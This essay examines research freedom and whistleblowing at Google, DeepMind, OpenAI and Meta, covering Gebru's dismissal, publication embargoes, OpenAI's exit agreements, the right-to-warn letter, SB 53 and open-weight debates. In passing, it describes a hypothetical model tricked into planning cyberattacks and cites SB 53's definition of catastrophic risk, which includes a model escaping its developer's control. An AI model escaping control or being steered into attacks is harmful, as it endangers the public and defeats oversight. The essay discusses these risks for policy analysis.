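In 2020, researchers at Google had a dispute with the company over scientific freedom. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was known for a 2018 study in which facial analysis software misclassified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time but rarely misclassified white men. In autumn 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors inside and outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper, and within weeks she no longer worked at Google.

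### The paper and Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors argued that language models absorb racial, gender and Western biases from their training text, and that training them causes large carbon emissions. They mostly reviewed published research, so trade secrets were hardly at issue. But the subject was close to Google's business. Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, points out that such models were involved in almost every English search query. According to Schwab, Google wanted the paper either retracted or stripped of Google employees' names, and Gebru refused.

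Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails giving both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document but could not tell her who had made them. She asked what she could change, wrote a detailed reply, and received the same order again.

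Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team disputed the complaint about timing in a public post, writing that almost half of all papers reached the company's reviewers with a day's notice or less, which would mean that Google enforced the two-week rule selectively.

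Dean's second point was stronger. He later told a staff meeting that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. In April 2021 Google engineers, including Dean, published a paper concluding that a widely cited estimate of the emissions from one automated search for a better model design was 88 times too high for a company with Google's data centres. Dean was therefore right that the figure needed correcting. But a reviewer could have asked for a correction, and scientists normally correct such figures by publishing a paper, as Google's engineers did.

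Gebru said she would leave on a date to be arranged unless she received the exact feedback and the names of everyone the managers had consulted. Meanwhile, she wrote to an internal mailing list that the company was silencing marginalised people, and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. Google reportedly judged that email inconsistent with what it expects of a manager. It ended her employment immediately and described this as accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Her description seems more accurate, because she had offered to leave at a later date, not immediately.

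Her request for the reviewers' names went beyond academic practice, since journal reviewers are usually anonymous. But journals do send authors the full text of the criticisms and let them respond. A journal editor would also normally exclude a reviewer with Dean's conflict of interest, because he ran the division developing the technology that the paper criticised. Google could still say that a peer had judged the paper, as Dean is an eminent computer scientist.

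### The review of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed that Google had added a layer of review for papers on "sensitive topics", in a report carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Employees said the policy began in June 2020. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, so the policy affected what they chose to study as well as what they could publish. The dozens of subjects included bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry, religion and self-driving vehicles. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

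Reuters found three papers that Google had asked authors to soften. One was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. In the second paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

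The third paper showed that an outsider can extract personal data and copyrighted text from a language model's training data. Getting it published took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. In February 2021 one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, described the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues, quoted in BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had removed the words "breach" and "sensitive". Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied trying to control the tone and said that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That explains the removal of "breach", which has a meaning in privacy law, but not the change to "concerns", an ordinary word for a scientist's opinion.

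Google could fairly say that these cases were exceptions. By Dean's count, its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and two of the three papers in the Reuters report kept at least part of their criticism. But outsiders learned of the edits only because employees leaked them, and outsiders cannot count the studies that researchers never began because they expected trouble. A rule that sends researchers to the public relations department before they start is likely to deter some studies.

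Mitchell proposed a test for telling quality control from censorship. She told Reuters that if researchers work within their expertise and the company blocks publication on grounds that good peer review would not accept, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". By this test, asking for a corrected emissions figure was legitimate, but asking for a positive tone was not.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the reaction outside Google

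Fortune (2020) reported that by 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru and asking the company to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. The number of signatories later reached almost 6,000, including 2,700 employees. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, promised an investigation, according to Fortune (2021).

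Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021 for moving electronic files outside the company. She said she did it to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Her case is a weaker example of academic freedom than Gebru's, because a university might also discipline a professor who copied confidential files, and her stated purpose was closer to whistleblowing than to research. Her stronger claim is about the paper, which she said Google had ordered her to remove her name from. The version that appeared online in January listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author.

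On the day of Mitchell's dismissal, research executives told staff they wanted to regain their trust. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director and Cambridge professor, to clarify the rules. A questionnaire would identify risky projects early, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani said Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Dean also announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. These changes could make review more predictable, but management still made the final decision on every paper.

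Academics outside the company also had some influence. Reviewers for the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main venue for research on the social effects of AI, accepted the paper by Gebru and her co-authors. About a week after Mitchell's dismissal, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that Google's sponsorship that year would not be in the community's best interests. According to Times Higher Education, he called it a pause while the conference revisited its sponsorship policy. In May the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned both dismissals and questioned whether they could keep Google as a sponsor.

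FAccT turned down Google's money but did not bar its researchers' papers. In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, the computer scientist Kirkham (2022) suggests going further. Conferences could refuse submissions from companies that do not respect academic freedom, and keep those companies' senior researchers off the committees that select papers. He argues that peer review should decide a paper's merits, and that Google took over this role when it ordered the withdrawal.

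This would give companies a reason to change, since researchers want to publish at good conferences. But it would also punish the scientists whose freedom is at stake. Someone like Carlini, who fought through more than a hundred emails to publish an awkward result, would have nowhere to send it. A company might also stop publishing academic papers. Kirkham's proposal for a separate review track is more promising. Paid reviewers would quickly assess papers that uncover wrongdoing, and authors could stay anonymous if they were in effect whistleblowers. Their contracts would still bind them, though, and colleagues could often guess who had written a paper.

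### DeepMind's rules since 2025

Google merged Gebru's former division, Google Brain, into DeepMind in 2023. By then OpenAI's ChatGPT had turned AI research into a commercial race, and the Washington Post reported that Dean had told staff they would share papers only after the work had been used in products. More detailed rules became public in April 2025, when seven current and former DeepMind scientists described them to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises their complaint as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

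DeepMind's "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* puts the embargo at up to six months and adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including some that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared them unfavourably with competitors. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers "for general use now".

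Google adopted the rules mainly because of competition, whereas its concern in 2020 was tone. Such an embargo is a fairly mild restriction. Companies have long delayed papers while they file patents, and after six months other scientists can still test the result, even if the field has moved on. Blocking an unfavourable comparison is worse, because nobody outside will ever see the result. Such a comparison also gives rivals no method to copy. A finding that Gemini performs badly on some task is useful mainly to customers and regulators, and to scientists deciding how far to trust the model.

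Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers about security flaws, and publishes them once the affected developer has had a chance to fix the flaws. Such a delay protects users, but Google would need a different argument for its embargo on strategic papers, which protects the company's lead.

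No public report since then has shown Google lifting these rules. Because they are internal, outsiders cannot confirm whether the embargo is still six months in late 2026 or how often managers refuse a paper outright. Google's other changes this year have been mixed. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers to discuss the largest questions about advanced AI. Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which deals with governments. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports worries that the team will lose access and independence. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts how Google reversed its position on gagging former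 staff after a challenge from the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, but freedom to criticise a former employer does not include a right to publish research done there.

### The employer's right to refuse a paper

Google's best defence is that, as a business, it pays for the research, owns the results and may have to answer in court for what its employees write. Its researchers accepted review when they took the job, and they can leave. A car maker would read its engineers' paper on the dangers of its brakes before letting them publish it under the company's name, and few people would call that an attack on science.

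Google could add that it offered Gebru's team a way to publish. If the team removed the Google employees' names, the paper could appear without Google seeming to endorse it, much as Guinness let Gosset publish as "Student". The paper did eventually appear, and the dispute made it far more famous than it would otherwise have been. But removing the names from a paper about language models hides from readers that Google employees wrote it, which matters in judging it, and denies the employees the credit on which a scientific career depends.

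People would object strongly if a car maker found that its brakes fail and kept it quiet, because drivers could get hurt. That objection wouldn't depend on the engineers' academic freedom. The same reasoning applies to research on the risks of an AI model, so a business's ordinary right to control its publications is weakest for safety findings.

DeepMind also has a relationship with academia that a car maker usually lacks. According to an account in Sifted, it attracted scientists by promising that they would do research without having to worry about making money. In 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Stanford, Berkeley or Microsoft. Google said on its public website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom. This reputation helps the company hire people who might otherwise become professors, and makes its claims about its own products more credible.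 Academics contribute to the reputation by reviewing the company's papers, usually without pay.

Readers of company research assume that researchers report what they find. Suppose a company's researchers carry out ten sound studies of its main model, and five reveal a serious problem. If managers release all five favourable papers and only one of the others, readers see a problem in one study out of six, although half of the studies found one. The published papers may all be accurate and peer reviewed, yet together they mislead. Conference reviewers cannot detect this, because they see only the papers that the company releases.

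A company can avoid misleading readers in this way without publishing everything. It could keep its training methods as trade secrets and still commit to releasing safety findings, or at least disclose how many papers it refused to publish and why. If it does neither, its papers can still contain good science, but readers should discount the overall picture they give of its products, as they would with any other material a company has selected.

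Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register publicly before enrolling patients, so that drug companies cannot quietly drop trials that go badly. The journals also ask authors to state what part the sponsor played in the decision to publish. AI conferences could set the same rules for safety tests of commercial models, but enforcing them against their most prominent contributors would not be easy. In 2024, for example, the journal Nature published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, without the code that it normally expects authors to share.

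## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Google's rules controlled what its researchers could publish, but OpenAI's contracts restricted people even after they had left. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing millions of dollars if they refused.

### How the agreements worked

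OpenAI is a private company, so employees can't sell their equity on a stock exchange. In 2024, many of them earned more in equity than in salary. Even after their equity had vested and become theirs, they could sell it only at tender offers, occasional sales that the company arranges.

When employees joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork that required anyone who left to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims against the company, within 60 days. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel their equity, including vested equity. Few employees seem to have thought much about this term. When they left, they found that the exit documents also contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

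The non-disparagement agreement had no end date, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it covered criticism based on public facts as well as confidential ones. For example, a former safety researcher who had signed it could not have read about a ChatGPT flaw in a newspaper and then said publicly that OpenAI should have caught it. According to a Vox passage reproduced by the programmer Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would have violated it. In return for signing, employees kept equity they had already earned.

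One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel the equity and wrote instead that anyone who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers. This threat was almost as serious, because equity is worth little to an owner who cannot sell it. In a December 2024 tender offer, for example, about 400 current and former employees were able to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each (Goldman, 2024).

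Most departing employees signed OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who wanted to be able to warn the public about AI, refused and put nearly 2 million dollars of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

### What OpenAI withdrew

The day after Vox's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained the 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, for the company that holds the equity. The papers let OpenAI cancel the equity of people who did not sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief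 executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, but the clause put the same pressure on departing staff either way.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

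These were real concessions, but they left the nondisclosure agreements in place. OpenAI also kept its discretion over tender offers, although it said it expected former employees to remain eligible, and the SoftBank sale included some of them. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed another AI company to propose similar terms, because OpenAI had only made a promise.

In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against contracts that discourage people from approaching regulators. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned against such contracts for more than a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August.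 He asked for the revised agreements and how many times staff had requested permission to give information to federal authorities.

### The four principles of the letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

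The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Until governments can oversee the companies properly, they wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
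2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

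The principle on confidential information is the most contentious, since an employee who is unhappy with a decision may sincerely believe that the process has failed. To limit this problem, the signatories agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Companies could therefore make public leaks much harder to justify by setting up a process that staff trust.

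Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused the companies of recklessness without giving many details. The lack of detail makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were. But the signatories were asking for permission to give such details, and those who had signed nondisclosure agreements could not freely do so.

### Dangers that broke no law

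Most US whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. In 2024 hardly any laws set safety standards for AI models, so a company could take serious risks without breaking the law. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most staff at the leading American laboratories, protects only reports of illegal conduct. Federal employees may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that rule doesn't cover private companies. New York protects private-sector staff who report dangers, and a federal law does the same for railway workers.

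Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, illustrate the gap with an invented case. A company's safety test shows that users can trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. Because it is unclear whether any of this is illegal, an employee fired for quietly telling a government agency might have had no legal remedy.

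### California, Congress and the EU

California responded with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026 and also imposes reporting duties on developers. Grassley and five other US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The EU's general whistleblower directive, from 2019, has covered violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
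|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees | Violations of law | Public authorities; managers and colleagues able to investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's duties | California's attorney general; federal authorities; managers and some colleagues |
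| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers and colleagues able to act |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and shareholders, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employers; public authorities; the public in limited cases |

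SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

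The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably fail this test. The damage would fall short of a billion dollars unless the attacks on infrastructure proved much worse than the evaluators expected, and a human would be directing the attack. The federal bill would probably protect the same employee, because it has no threshold of deaths or dollars. SB 53 might still help if the company had made a materially false statement about a risk that counts as catastrophic. It forbids large developers to make such statements, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that any employee may report a violation under the general statute.

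It is also unclear whom SB 53 protects. Its definition of a protected employee could include everyone who works on information security, but a court might limit it to a few members of the safety team. San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts also covered contractors, but legislators narrowed the protection. The law applies only to companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, or have begun to. In January 2026 LawAI knew of two, OpenAI and xAI. If those are the only two, the law's rules on catastrophic risk would not have protected the DeepMind signatories of the 2024 letter.

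SB 53 gives the employees it does cover some strong protections. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report monthly on the investigation, and report to directors every quarter. The law, as published on FindLaw, also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

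In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection between her objections and the firing, and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's rule on proof would help in such a dispute only if the executive's warning met the law's narrow definitions, and a warning about child safety might not.

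The penalties are weak too. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. In 2024 the SEC obtained an $18 million penalty in one case under a rule that forbids companies even to impose agreements that would stop people from reporting to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar rule for AI. The federal bill would void any contract clause that waives a whistleblower's rights, but employees who don't know that a clause is void may obey it anyway. California's SB 53 goes further than the bill by forbidding developers to make contracts that prevent protected reports.

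Sayidali and colleagues identify two other gaps in the federal proposals. Unpaid academics and other outside testers would get no protection, and the text does not say whether taking back equity counts as retaliation. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a court could read to cover exclusion from a tender offer, but a former employee might wait years for a ruling. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill does not cover reports of violations of state AI law. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, but Congress had not enacted them by late August.

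The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a danger may itself be a violation that staff can report, even if the danger breaks no other law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI considers relevant to the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. However, an engineer in California with an American contract may find it hard to rely on European law.

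Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects disclosure to the public. Kokotajlo wanted to criticise OpenAI openly, but these measures would mainly have let him speak to officials. Former employees' freedom to criticise OpenAI in public still depends in large part on the company's promise of May 2024.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The next dispute about openness at OpenAI concerned economic research. In 2023 its researchers had helped write a widely cited paper estimating that language models could affect at least 10 percent of the work tasks done by about 80 percent of American workers. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them,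 the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that it was more than a research institution, and that because it was putting AI into the world, people expected it to build solutions as well as publish research about problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the team's work, which included studying where AI might cause disruption.

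There is less public evidence than in Google's case, because nobody has leaked edited drafts that would show what managers changed. Kwon has a point that a company should try to fix the problems it causes, but that doesn't justify publishing less about them. Governments and workers need to know which jobs are at risk before they can judge a solution. Outside economists can't easily do this research themselves, because OpenAI holds the detailed records of how people use ChatGPT.

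American whistleblower laws would have done little to help the economists. A forecast that AI will put accountants out of work doesn't reveal a crime or the kind of danger to public health or safety that these laws cover. Their complaint was about academic freedom. They wanted to study a question properly and publish the answer, even if it embarrassed their employer.

### The right to disclose and the freedom to inquire

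A whistleblower's right depends on what someone has learned, whatever their profession. Under the federal bill, a security guard who learns that a company has left a dangerous model unprotected could have this right. The guard needs only a reasonable belief, which may turn out to be wrong and doesn't have to meet the standards of peer review. Scholars must meet a higher standard under academic freedom, but it also covers research unrelated to danger.

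Suppose a company scientist wants to test whether a new model can help a novice make a virus more contagious, and a manager cancels the test. The scientist has no result to report. They could tell a regulator about the cancellation, which might violate a testing duty if one exists, but a whistleblower law would not give them the computers to run the test. A company can therefore respect every whistleblower's rights and still prevent its staff from learning whether its models are dangerous. Whistleblower laws don't protect the choice of research question, which is one of the four conditions of academic freedom, and they offer only a narrow substitute for another, the freedom to publish.

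If the scientist does run the test and the model succeeds, the two rights may support different responses. A whistleblower can tell the attorney general that the model is dangerous, while a scholar would normally publish the method so that others can check it. Because the method might help someone make the virus, whistleblowing is the safer way to warn people, although it gives other scientists less chance to find a mistake in the test.

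### Secrecy as a protection against misuse

Companies can use the same example to defend confidentiality, and OpenAI gave safety as one reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. Staff who decide for themselves what is safe to reveal will sometimes judge badly. Bullock and Arnold, who favour whistleblower protection, warn that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors.

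This argument supports nondisclosure agreements that cover dangerous technical details, but not OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which also covered criticism that revealed nothing secret. It also could not justify forbidding people to mention that they had signed a non-disparagement agreement, since knowing about the agreement would not help anyone build a weapon.

The argument is also weak against confidential reports to officials, who can receive a warning without making the method public. It would be stronger if officials could not keep the information safe, and LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the attorney general. Legislators could fix that by requiring secure handling, which would also protect the whistleblower.

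Public disclosure of confidential information is harder to assess. An employee can often say that a model has a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it, but even then attackers may learn that an approach is worth trying. But a private report may achieve nothing. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Until that changes, an employee whose warning has gone unanswered has a reasonable case for going public, if they leave out whatever would help someone cause the harm.

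## Meta and Yann LeCun's case for open science

Google and OpenAI have defended secrecy partly on safety grounds. Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, argues that secrecy makes science worse and leaves too much power with a few companies. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn about AI, while LeCun became the best-known scientist to call fears about AI exaggerated. He invokes scientific freedom mainly against governments, and for twelve years he did so as an employee of Meta, which had its own reasons for wanting AI to be open.

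### FAIR and the Llama models

In December 2013, Facebook (now Meta) hired LeCun, who had been a professor at New York University for ten years, to found its laboratory for Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). He kept his professorship. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced the laboratory in person at an academic conference, according to Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025).

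LeCun modelled FAIR on Bell Labs, where he had once worked. In a conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes the method as hiring the best people, giving them the means and a good direction, and getting out of their way. FAIR's scientists published their papers and often their code, including PyTorch, a free programming library that much of the field uses to build neural networks. LeCun thinks publishing helped the company too. He says that good scientists won't work where they can't discuss their research, and that peer review makes them use sounder methods and gives managers an outside opinion of work whose commercial value may not appear for twenty years.

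FAIR therefore came closer to the four conditions of academic freedom than most company laboratories. But its scientists had this freedom only as long as Meta allowed it. One FAIR team predicted the structures of more than 600 million proteins and published them in 2022. Meta dissolved the team the next year as it turned towards commercial AI, and in October 2025 it made drastic cuts to FAIR as a whole. A university normally can't dismiss a tenured professor because it has lost interest in their subject.

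Meta's most influential releases were the Llama language models. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the first one to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. That July, Meta released Llama 2 openly and allowed commercial use. Unlike a professor, LeCun needed the chief executive's permission for this. He had argued for it at weekly leadership meetings until Zuckerberg agreed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

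### The argument for open release

LeCun bases his case on how easily scientists fool themselves. He says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of company laboratories and come to look amazing because nobody challenged them. He therefore claims that an unpublished advance is not research. Similar reasoning applies to safety, because anyone who has a model's weights can measure how often it gives dangerous answers, look inside it for the causes, and repeat the test a year later on the same model. A company that offers a model only through its own website can change the model or block the tester at any time.

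Meta's own release of Llama 4 shows why such checks matter. In April 2025 Meta advertised the model's high score on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but it had entered a version tuned for conversation. Because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version, the site could test that too, and it ranked far lower. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little.

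In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun also argued that open release spreads power. People get more and more of their information through AI assistants, and no assistant is free of bias. He fears that democracy and smaller languages and cultures will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants. He wants a variety of them for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, but they could adapt an open one.

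To make that possible, LeCun helped start Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared model together. Each participant would train on its own data with its own computers and send the others only the resulting parameters, so a national library's text, for example, would never leave the country. LeCun had tried to interest Meta's leaders in taking a leading role, but in his words that "didn't quite fly".

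Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a related argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience, and that safety rules which concentrate AI in a few hands could undo gains made since the Enlightenment. He preferred regulating high-risk uses of AI to regulating the models themselves. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) also supported open models, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories, including Meta, argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

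LeCun's remaining argument is that open research makes faster progress. He thinks a problem that a small group can solve in secret was probably not very hard, and that human-level machine intelligence will require a whole scientific community to exchange ideas. This is the same argument as Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle. The recent record is mixed. Today's language models are based on the transformer, which Google published, but the companies with the strongest models now keep their methods secret, and this has not visibly slowed them. LeCun could answer that they are refining a known idea and that the next one will come from open research, though nobody can check that prediction yet.

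### The printing press, from 2023 to 2026

LeCun first compared restrictions on AI to restrictions on printing while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In March 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their strongest models for six months, he joked on Twitter that the Catholic Church had called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. In April he called the proposed pause a new wave of obscurantism, a deliberate effort to keep people from knowledge. In September, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that scientists should be able to exchange ideas, papers, code and trained models freely.

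LeCun gave a fuller version to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. He said printing made Europeans better informed and also led to two centuries of religious conflict, but nobody today would call it a bad invention. The Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic. LeCun had assumed its rulers wanted only to protect religious dogma, until a government minister from the United Arab Emirates told him they also wanted to protect the calligraphers' trade.

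Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and thought the company was too concerned with short-term gains. He founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a Paris company that soon raised about a billion euros, and became its executive chairman while remaining a professor at NYU. AMI Labs is building world models, systems that predict how an action will change their surroundings. Kitson describes the company as committed to open source.

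LeCun used the comparison several times in his new position. In June 2026, at the Paris trade fair VivaTech, he applied it to the US government's block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. Days later at the UN, he called security limits on access to AI "akin to medieval obscurantism". On 22 November he made the same charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes LeCun's post on X, which accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since 2019 so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would "stay in control". LeCun likened this to the Ottoman ban.

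In 2023 LeCun used the comparison to defend the freedom to do research against a proposed pause. By 2026 he was mostly defending the distribution of finished models and attacking a competitor's motives. The freedom he defended in 2023 is close to what academic freedom protects, but his later argument has more to do with who may own and use a technology.

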